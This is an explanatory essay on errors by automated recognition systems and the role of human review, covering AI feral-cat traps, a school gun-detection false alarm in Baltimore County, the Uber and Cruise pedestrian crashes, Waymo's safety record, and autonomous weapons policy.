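The Humane Animal Net Device, or HAND trap, also uses a camera and image recognition to identify cats, but it drops a soft net over the animal and sends an alert to a phone. Bush Heritage Australia (2025), a conservation charity, developed it with two partners. The trap caught its first cat in June 2025, and the partners then began installing more than 100 traps at nine sites. If the classifier mistakes a bandicoot for a cat, the person who answers the alert can let the bandicoot go.

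Mistaken captures are a concern. One of the partners told Bush Heritage Australia that earlier traps without AI on French Island, in Victoria, had regularly caught bandicoots and echidnas. The announcement gives no error rate for the new trap, so it's unclear how much image recognition has reduced the problem. But a mistaken capture does less harm than a mistaken poisoning, so the trap can reasonably drop its net when the classifier is less certain. It could then catch some of the cats that a Felixer with a stricter threshold would not poison.

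A capture is reversible only if the animal is unhurt and someone arrives in time to release it. Leghold traps in the Western Australian forest injured 45% of the non-target animals they caught, and 12% of those captures ended in death. A soft net should be gentler, but an animal under it may still overheat or panic, and an alert is of little use if the nearest ranger is a day's drive away.

### The costs of each method and of doing nothing

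The net trap needs a person for every capture. A Felixer resets itself after each shot but still takes a lot of work. In the desert, every unit went back to the manufacturer for repair at least once, and running the devices cost about 219 Australian dollars a day, including staff time. This came to A$274 for each cat shot at in one month and A$597 in the next. A professional shooter at the same site cost A$299 per cat on one visit and A$571 on another.

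Older methods do much more harm to other animals. Wayne and colleagues compared them in the same forest:

| Method | Cats | Native animals |
|---|---|---|
| Felixer, standard setting, per 100 nights | 0.8 shot at | 1.1 shot at |
| Leghold traps, per 100 nights | 0.6 caught | 4.8 caught |
| Poison baits, per 100 baits | 0.1 taken | 67–88 taken |

The Felixer figure for native animals includes six shots at species with a high tolerance to 1080. The researchers left these shots out of their own comparison. None of the Felixer's seven wrong shots is likely to have been fatal. An agency that rejects the Felixer over these errors and goes back to baits could therefore poison more native animals.

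Leaving feral cats alive also causes permanent harm. Page reports that a feral cat kills about two animals a day. At that rate, one cat kills about 180 animals during a three-month camera-only trial. Page also reports that cats were a significant factor in 27 of Australia's 47 extinctions of reptiles, birds and mammals.

But killing one cat doesn't necessarily save two animals a day, because another cat may take its place. In the desert, cameras detected cats less than half as often in the area with Felixers as in the area next to it (19.1 against 45.7 detections per 100 camera nights), though the two areas may have differed in other ways. In the forest, only one of four trials showed a significant fall in cat numbers compared with an untreated site, and new cats moved in quickly. The NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *New study shows why many feral cat control programs don't work* (2026) describes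 a study in which experts expected only 71 of 864 combinations of methods and conditions to reduce cat numbers enough to protect native wildlife.

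## Does human review stop a false alarm in time?

The Felixer poisons an animal without human review, but a person can check the image from a school's gun detector before anyone calls the police. This check can be fast. When a camera system in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a pupil's bag of crisps as a gun in October 2025, school and police staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. Armed officers still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed the pupil, because the school's principal had missed the cancellation and reported the alert.

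### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who decide whether to forward them to the school district.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it. Cancelling the alert is meant to end the matter. Principals and other staff get the same messages, but only for their information.

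On 20 October, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating crisps. The district and the police agree on this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the district an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
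| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

By 7:23, a cancelled alert about an object had become a report of an armed person. An officer who hears only that report has no reason to ask whether anyone has checked the image. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what followed. Eight officers ran towards the four teenagers, several with guns drawn, ordered them onto their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. Afterwards one officer said, "It's the Omnilert," and another thanked the students for not running away.

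The district seems to have been unsure of its own procedure. Its spokesperson first told The Baltimore Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, then clarified that principals should contact the central safety staff instead.

### Findings and allegations

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, published its investigation in November 2025, and the Baltimore Banner quotes its explanation of the principal's mistake. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Someone zooming in like this on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

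The investigators also found that 15 people received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The district told them that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but it had no attendance records to prove this. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports another finding, that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

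In November 2026, the four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. Their lawyers' announcement, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), contains the claim that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun. A second summary, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, describes how the principal allegedly sent the school's police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. The claims differ in how well the public evidence supports them:

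| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Staff cancelled the alert by 7:06 pm | District and police timeline; the students agree |
| The principal did not see the cancellation in time | Inspector general's finding |
| Omnilert's own staff reviewed the image and passed it on | Omnilert's statement to the press |
| The software gave a 90% probability of a gun | Allegation |
| The principal forwarded a screenshot of the original alert | Allegation |
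| More than 99% of the district's alerts were false | Allegation; goes further than the inspector general's finding |

If the allegation is true, the screenshot matters because it would still show a suspected gun even if the message in the alert system changed when someone canceled the alert.

Allen's family also suspects racial bias, since all four teenagers are Black. The inspector general found no evidence of it and noted that the software detects objects, not race. That is weak evidence against bias, because a program can make more errors on one group without receiving race as an input. A stronger test would compare false alarm rates for pupils of different races doing the same things.

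### The bag or the hand?

Omnilert and the inspector general explain the false alarm differently. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it had made it look like a gun, and that it would still look like one to most people. The inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. The investigators said that in the image Allen held an unidentified item near the hip or pocket, and that the item stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Matthews reports that the investigators also considered the item's reflective properties part of the cause.

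Both accounts include the way Allen held the bag, so they overlap more than the headlines suggest. Neither shows which part of the image raised the score. To find out, someone would have to edit the image, for instance by removing the bag from his hand, and run the software again. Researchers ran a similar test on chest X-rays by swapping the side markers.

It is also unclear whether this was an unintuitive failure. Allen, who saw the image when the police produced it, said that it looked like a bag of crisps, and the district's reviewers reached the same conclusion within two minutes. But Omnilert's staff forwarded the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held". So at least some people made the same error as the software, though they knew that it had already flagged the image. A fairer test would be to show the image to people who know nothing about the case, among similar images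 with and without guns, but Omnilert has declined to release it on privacy grounds.

### When nearly every alert ends in a cancellation

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, about 4,000 of every 100,000 flagged objects would reach the district, and fewer than 40 would require a police call.

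The lawsuit goes too far in treating the other 99% as false positives. Some alerts showed replica weapons, which a detector can hardly be expected to tell from real ones on a security camera. Detecting a police officer's gun would also be correct, though it needs no response. Still, given these figures, a score of 90% shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of an armed attacker, because real threats are so rare in the camera footage.

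They also show how much depends on cancellations. If more than 99 of every 100 alerts end without a police call, then the system is safe only if people reliably treat a cancelled alert as cancelled. Every additional person who gets the alert and can call the police is another way for this to fail. Suppose that 12 people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a cancelled alert as real. The chance that at least one of them does so is

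1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%

Across 1,000 alerts, this would produce about 12 police calls for alerts that reviewers had already cancelled, more than the number of necessary calls. With only two extra recipients, there would be about two such calls.

This is why adding people to a system doesn't always make it safer. Adding a second reviewer will stop more false alarms if both must approve an alert before anyone calls the police, but more false alarms will reach the police if either can call alone. The district intended to require both approvals, but it also sent alerts to principals, who could contact an officer on their own.

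Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the county had not had any false positives. He also described contacting parents about pupils with toy weapons, so his count apparently leaves out alerts about toys. Under this arrangement, if the security team dismisses an alert about a real gun, nobody at the school will have seen the image.

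### The gun that Omnilert did not report

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then died of a self-inflicted wound. The school's Omnilert system raised no alarm before the shooting.

The district said the system did not activate because of the gunman's position relative to the cameras (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). Omnilert later said, in a statement printed in full in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, that the district had connected the software to about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert also believes that the gunman kept the weapon hidden until the shooting. After the shooting, the software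 detected police officers' drawn guns through the same camera.

If this account is right, the software never received a picture of the gun, so the case is a miss by the whole security system and we can learn little about the classifier from it. A student whom the gunman wounded sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has decided whether the allegation is true.

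Human review could not have helped at Antioch, because reviewers see only the images that the software flags. More reviewers can help a district reduce false alarms, but they will not find guns that the software missed. Reviewers can also cause misses by cancelling correct alerts.

An alert can prevent the first shot only if the gun is in view for longer than it takes to detect it, check the image and get someone to the scene. Omnilert's chief executive told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds, but at Kenwood the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that most attackers take out their weapon just before using it, so even a perfect detector would have almost no chance of preventing a shooting.

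That objection is strong for a case like Antioch. It is weaker when an attacker walks through a building with a gun in hand, as the Nashville district says happened at the city's Covenant School in 2023, because an early alert might help people in other rooms. But Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, both point out that no data yet show that gun detection software prevents school shootings. Doing nothing about a real gun can cause permanent harm, but it is hard to weigh false alarms against lives saved without knowing how often the software would prevent that harm.

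### How a machine's answer can sway the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who relies on the machine's answer is no longer an independent check on it.

A reviewer can fall into this error while reasoning quite sensibly. Suppose a reviewer looks at an image and judges that it is five times as likely to show up when the object is a bag as when it is a gun. If the software has reported a 90% probability of a gun, and the reviewer takes that as the starting point, the odds of a gun are

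9/1 × 1/5 = 1.8, or a probability of 64%

If the reviewer instead starts from a record in which one alert in 100 shows a real gun, the odds are

1/99 × 1/5 ≈ 0.002, or a probability of 0.2%

The reviewer saw the same thing in both cases but would call the police in one and cancel the alert in the other. The first calculation is wrong because it treats the score and the reviewer's impression as separate evidence, although both come from the same picture. It also assumes the score is calibrated for that school. Reviewers could avoid both mistakes by recording what they see before they learn the score. The same precaution would suit radiologists who read mammograms with a program that suggests a rating.

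Reviewers can also develop the opposite habit of cancelling every alert without looking. If 99 of every 100 alerts need no action, a reviewer who does this will be right 99% of the time. A district therefore can't tell from a high rate of correct cancellations whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could find out by occasionally inserting test images of real guns, as long as nobody outside the review team receives them.

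Reviewers also need enough time, since people were no longer better than classifiers at recognizing rotated objects when they saw the picture only briefly. Reviewers may catch more errors if the system shows them which pixels influenced its answer, as people did in the study by Folke and colleagues.

### Face matches and look-alikes

Reviewers face a harder problem with face recognition, which led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in 2020. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a face recognition program measures how similar two faces are. To identify a suspect, police can compare a security camera image with a large collection of photographs of known people and look at the closest matches.

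This search picks out people who look like the suspect, whether or not the suspect is in the collection. If the collection contains 10 million photographs, and one stranger in a million resembles the suspect closely enough to count as a match, the search will return about ten innocent people. Even if the suspect is also in the collection, each match has about a one in 11 chance of being the right person.

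An officer who compares the two photographs in such a match is likely to repeat the program's error, because the program has already picked out a similar face, whereas someone looking at a bag of crisps has a good chance of catching the error. A witness who picks the matched person from a set of photographs also adds little, because an innocent look-alike would seem familiar too. Evidence unrelated to the person's face, such as where they were at the time of the crime, would be better.

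### Making a cancellation stick

At Kenwood, too, someone could have gathered independent evidence by checking other frames or other cameras, or by phoning a coach. In Charles County, Stoddard's team often sends the principal a picture of the pupil and asks who it is, which adds information unavailable to the software or a distant reviewer.

The Kenwood reviewers reached the right answer with the evidence they had. They could cancel the alert in Omnilert's system, but their decision did not bind the principal, the school's police officer or the precinct. The Lawyers' Committee recommends requiring the designated reviewers' agreement before anyone can override a cancellation. This rule would have stopped the principal's report, but it would also make a wrong cancellation harder to correct, so the reviewers would have to be reachable immediately, including after school hours.

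The district responded mainly with more training and reminders, and it agreed to the inspector general's recommendations. These include reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app should make a cancellation harder to miss, but it wouldn't update a screenshot that someone has already sent. Training depends on people remembering a rarely used procedure when they think a pupil may have a gun.

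The Lawyers' Committee's other proposals deal with this more directly. The alert system would automatically record cancellations in the police dispatch system, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would learn that the call had started with an AI alert. Any of these steps could have worked at Kenwood even after the principal's mistake, because the alert had been inactive for 11 minutes when the principal reported it.

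A reliable link to the dispatcher would also make it less risky to act before the review ends. If the police had set out at 7:04 and needed six minutes to arrive, a cancellation at 7:06 would have left four minutes to turn them back. Sending officers is reversible until they confront someone, but only if the cancellation reaches them on the way. Fewer than one alert in 100 requires the police, so a district could hardly send them every time, but it could send them for the few alerts that its reviewers find hard to judge.

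## What happens when there is no time for human review?

At Kenwood, reviewers needed two minutes to cancel a false alarm. A car approaching a pedestrian may have only a second or two, so its software has to act before anyone can check its labels. In two well-documented crashes, self-driving cars misjudged what was in front of them, but the harm also depended on how engineers had programmed the cars to respond. Waymo's driverless cars still make odd mistakes, yet by the company's count they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Autonomous weapons have no comparable public safety record, which makes it much harder to judge whether machines should choose targets.

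### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second record of the crash.

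The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The system labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". This task is similar to an image classifier's, though the system was not strictly an image classifier because most of the labels in the record came from lidar.

The software used the label to predict where the object would go:

1. It gave the object a typical goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.
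2. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions.
3. If the label changed, it ignored all the earlier positions.

The third rule was especially harmful because it takes at least two positions to work out a speed. If an object is 8 metres from the car's path and a second later is 6.6 metres away, it is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in just under five seconds. Without the first position, there is no way to tell whether the object is moving.

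| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
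| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Every change of label except the last made the woman appear to stand still. Whenever the label stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road. According to the NTSB, it never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could have foreseen this problem, since its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

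### Why the Uber car braked too late

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres away. The software normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by only 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required stronger braking or a faster increase, the software suppressed braking for one second to give itself time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently.

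The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what immediate hard braking could have achieved. Police determined that the car could slow down at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². At 43 mph (19.3 m/s), the stopping distance is

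speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

That is slightly less than the 22 metres left. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, reached a similar conclusion by simulating its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been worse.

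Earlier recognition would have made hard braking unnecessary. Within the software's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to predict the woman's path correctly a little over two seconds before impact. By then, its sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she had been looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB also partly blamed Uber's poor safety management. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced its crews from two people to one. It had also done too little about people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works, a problem related to automation bias.

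Recognition was a weakness, since an attentive driver would probably have seen the woman in time. But if the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected that something was moving into the car's path, however it labelled her. Uber later made this change, removed the braking delay and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version had both better recognition and better rules, so we can't tell from the simulation how much each contributed.

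### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a collision on its side |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
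| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 | Its wheels no longer turn in step, which triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise (2024) gave California regulators a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Just before the impact, the car's lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The collision software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side collision, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

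The woman's label had also been intermittent before the impact, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect what the car did afterwards. Cruise's collision rules treated every object that wasn't a vehicle, including an unidentified one, as a person. The rules therefore protected against one kind of labelling error, but not against an error about where the person was.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car shouldn't have moved until remote staff had checked the scene. This criticism is convincing because there was time to check. Remote staff connected within five seconds, and a stationary car would mainly have delayed traffic. The car could have moved later, whereas dragging a person can cause permanent injury. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been under pressure to move cars quickly because earlier breakdowns had blocked streets.

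It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman in the first place. Exponent wrote in its summary for Cruise that the collision may have been unavoidable. But Koopman cites a calculation in the same analysis that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. She was then about 6.6 metres away. If the Cruise car could brake as hard as the Uber car, it needed about 3.8 metres to stop from 18.4 mph, which would leave a third of a second for its computers and brakes to respond. That is plausible for a machine but not for a person, since Exponent estimates that most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard.

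Exponent acknowledges that an alert human driver would have noticed the collision and would not have driven on without checking. The car's left camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that an updated car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise has since shut down. NHTSA also examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, three of them with injuries, and the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian every time.

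### Waymo's injury record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those expected from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
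|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 48% |

At the published rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes (0.67 per million miles), and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance (3.77 per million miles).

The human figure is partly an estimate because police don't hear about every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The comparison for serious injuries has no such correction and still favours Waymo, but it implies only about three serious crashes by Waymo's cars.

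The reduction in the injury rate also depends on the city. Waymo's rate was similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles (0.67 and 0.86), but the human rate was much higher in San Francisco (6.71 against 2.49), so the reduction was 90% there and 65% in Los Angeles. These figures come from Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, and Waymo lists the reports so that others can repeat the calculation. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

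### Waymo's failures at road closures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, its second such halt of the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's restriction will remain until the company fixes the problems.

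Most drivers would understand that a line of police cars means "stay back", so these errors seem unintuitive. The public reports don't establish whether Waymo's cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and chose the wrong response. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, no collisions or injuries resulted.

Strange errors and a low injury rate can easily coexist. Suppose a driverless car prevents 90% of the injury crashes that human drivers have, but adds 0.29 crashes per million miles that a person would never cause. Its total rate is

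3.77 × 0.1 + 0.29 ≈ 0.67

That rate equals Waymo's and is 82% below the human rate, even though more than 40% of the remaining crashes are of a new kind. These proportions are invented, but they show why we can't judge from a list of odd failures whether a self-driving car is more dangerous than a human driver.

The injury record is no reason to excuse the freeway failures either, because Waymo compares its cars only with people driving on surface streets. An 82% reduction there is weak evidence about safety in a freeway construction zone, where workers may be on foot near fast traffic. California's response fits this evidence fairly well, because the state restricted the cars where they had shown a specific problem and let them keep driving in the city.

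### Military target recognition in tests

Weapons designers face a harder version of the same problem, because they have fewer relevant images and an enemy will try to confuse the system. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, describes an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When it then had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time but indicated 90% confidence.

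In the earlier example, where a wrong act loses 5, acting at an accuracy of 25% would lose 3.5 on average. The threshold of 0.83 would not have stopped these acts, because the program's confidence was above it. The satellite classifiers that stayed confident under heavy cloud pose the same danger.

The figures are only approximate, since they come from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, who gave the accuracy as "maybe about 25 percent". The viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, and the article doesn't separate their effects. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. But suitable data are hard to get, because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians. Some developers therefore use artificial images, which help only if they resemble what the sensor will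 record in combat.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a detector without being detected. Engineers had trained it on Marines walking around. Two of the Marines somersaulted towards it for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A human guard would almost certainly have noticed the two under the box, who were giggling. The Marines didn't need the calculations used to design printed adversarial objects.

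This is an anecdote about one prototype, and newer detectors may well handle somersaults. It still shows how easily an opponent can behave in ways the training data doesn't cover. The prototype missed the Marines, but a detector that relies on how soldiers usually look or move may also mistake a civilian who moves that way for a soldier.

### Recognition errors and intelligence errors in combat

A strike can hit the wrong target even if every image classifier works perfectly. If a database lists a school as a military building, a missile that correctly recognises the building will still hit the school.

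The most prominent recent case seems to have resulted from poor records and poor checking rather than a classifier's mistake. On 28 February 2026, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that a US investigation had found the United States responsible. Critics have blamed errors in the war on excessive reliance on AI, but The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times investigation that traced the school strike to failures in outdated target databases, including a missed note that the site was a school.

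AI could still have contributed by increasing the pace. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association, an average of about one every four minutes. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* argues that the Air Force's pursuit of speed causes such failures, and describes a goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, if properly checking each target took ten minutes, about 167 people would have to be checking targets at all times. The lack of time for human review is then partly a choice about speed and staff, unlike in the last second before a car crash.

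AI could also help people find errors in the records. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public maps and sending any conflict to a person. This check would be useful because public maps are a separate source of evidence.

Much less public evidence exists on how well machines recognise targets in combat. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". This fits the test results, but the source makes weapons and the claim includes no error rate. Wrong strikes may also become harder to count. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that the Pentagon had cut the team assessing civilian casualties in the Middle East command from ten people to one. A military that doesn't investigate its strikes may never learn how often its systems were wrong, whereas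 a car company has to report its crashes to a regulator.

### Should a machine be allowed to decide to kill?

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its 2021 position rests partly on the view that leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software is wrong in itself, so the objection would remain even if the machines made fewer errors than soldiers.

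The ICRC's other main argument concerns reliability. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare people who are wounded or surrendering. A classifier labels people by appearance, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing and intends to do. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or a fighter about to surrender. An error can also recur in every copy of a weapon and kill people before anyone discovers it.

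People who support some use of autonomous weapons, including the US government, reply that soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, out of fear, exhaustion or bad information. If a machine made fewer such errors, banning it could lead to more deaths. Waymo's record shows that machines' strange mistakes aren't enough reason to dismiss this argument. Waiting for a person to review a decision also isn't necessarily safer. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and failing to stop the missile could kill its crew.

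This argument depends on evidence from the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Waymo's comparison draws on hundreds of millions of miles. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks would take about 3,000 independent, realistic trials without an error. The result would lose much of its value once the enemy changed its camouflage or the weapon moved to another region.

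Limits on place, time and target make the problem easier to manage. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over open water for ten minutes will encounter far fewer kinds of objects than a drone searching a city for fighters. It can identify targets by speed and direction as well as appearance, and a missile has nobody on board. The two sides partly agree, since the ICRC also recommends such limits for the weapons it would not ban. They mainly disagree about weapons that target people, where the evidence is weakest and errors are least reversible.

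US policy sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Developers have to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must also operate within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

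International rules have been slower to develop. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called on states to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Diplomats in Geneva were already discussing the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, but it did not commit states to a treaty. The group works by consensus, so a few states that want to keep these weapons can block rules that most others support.
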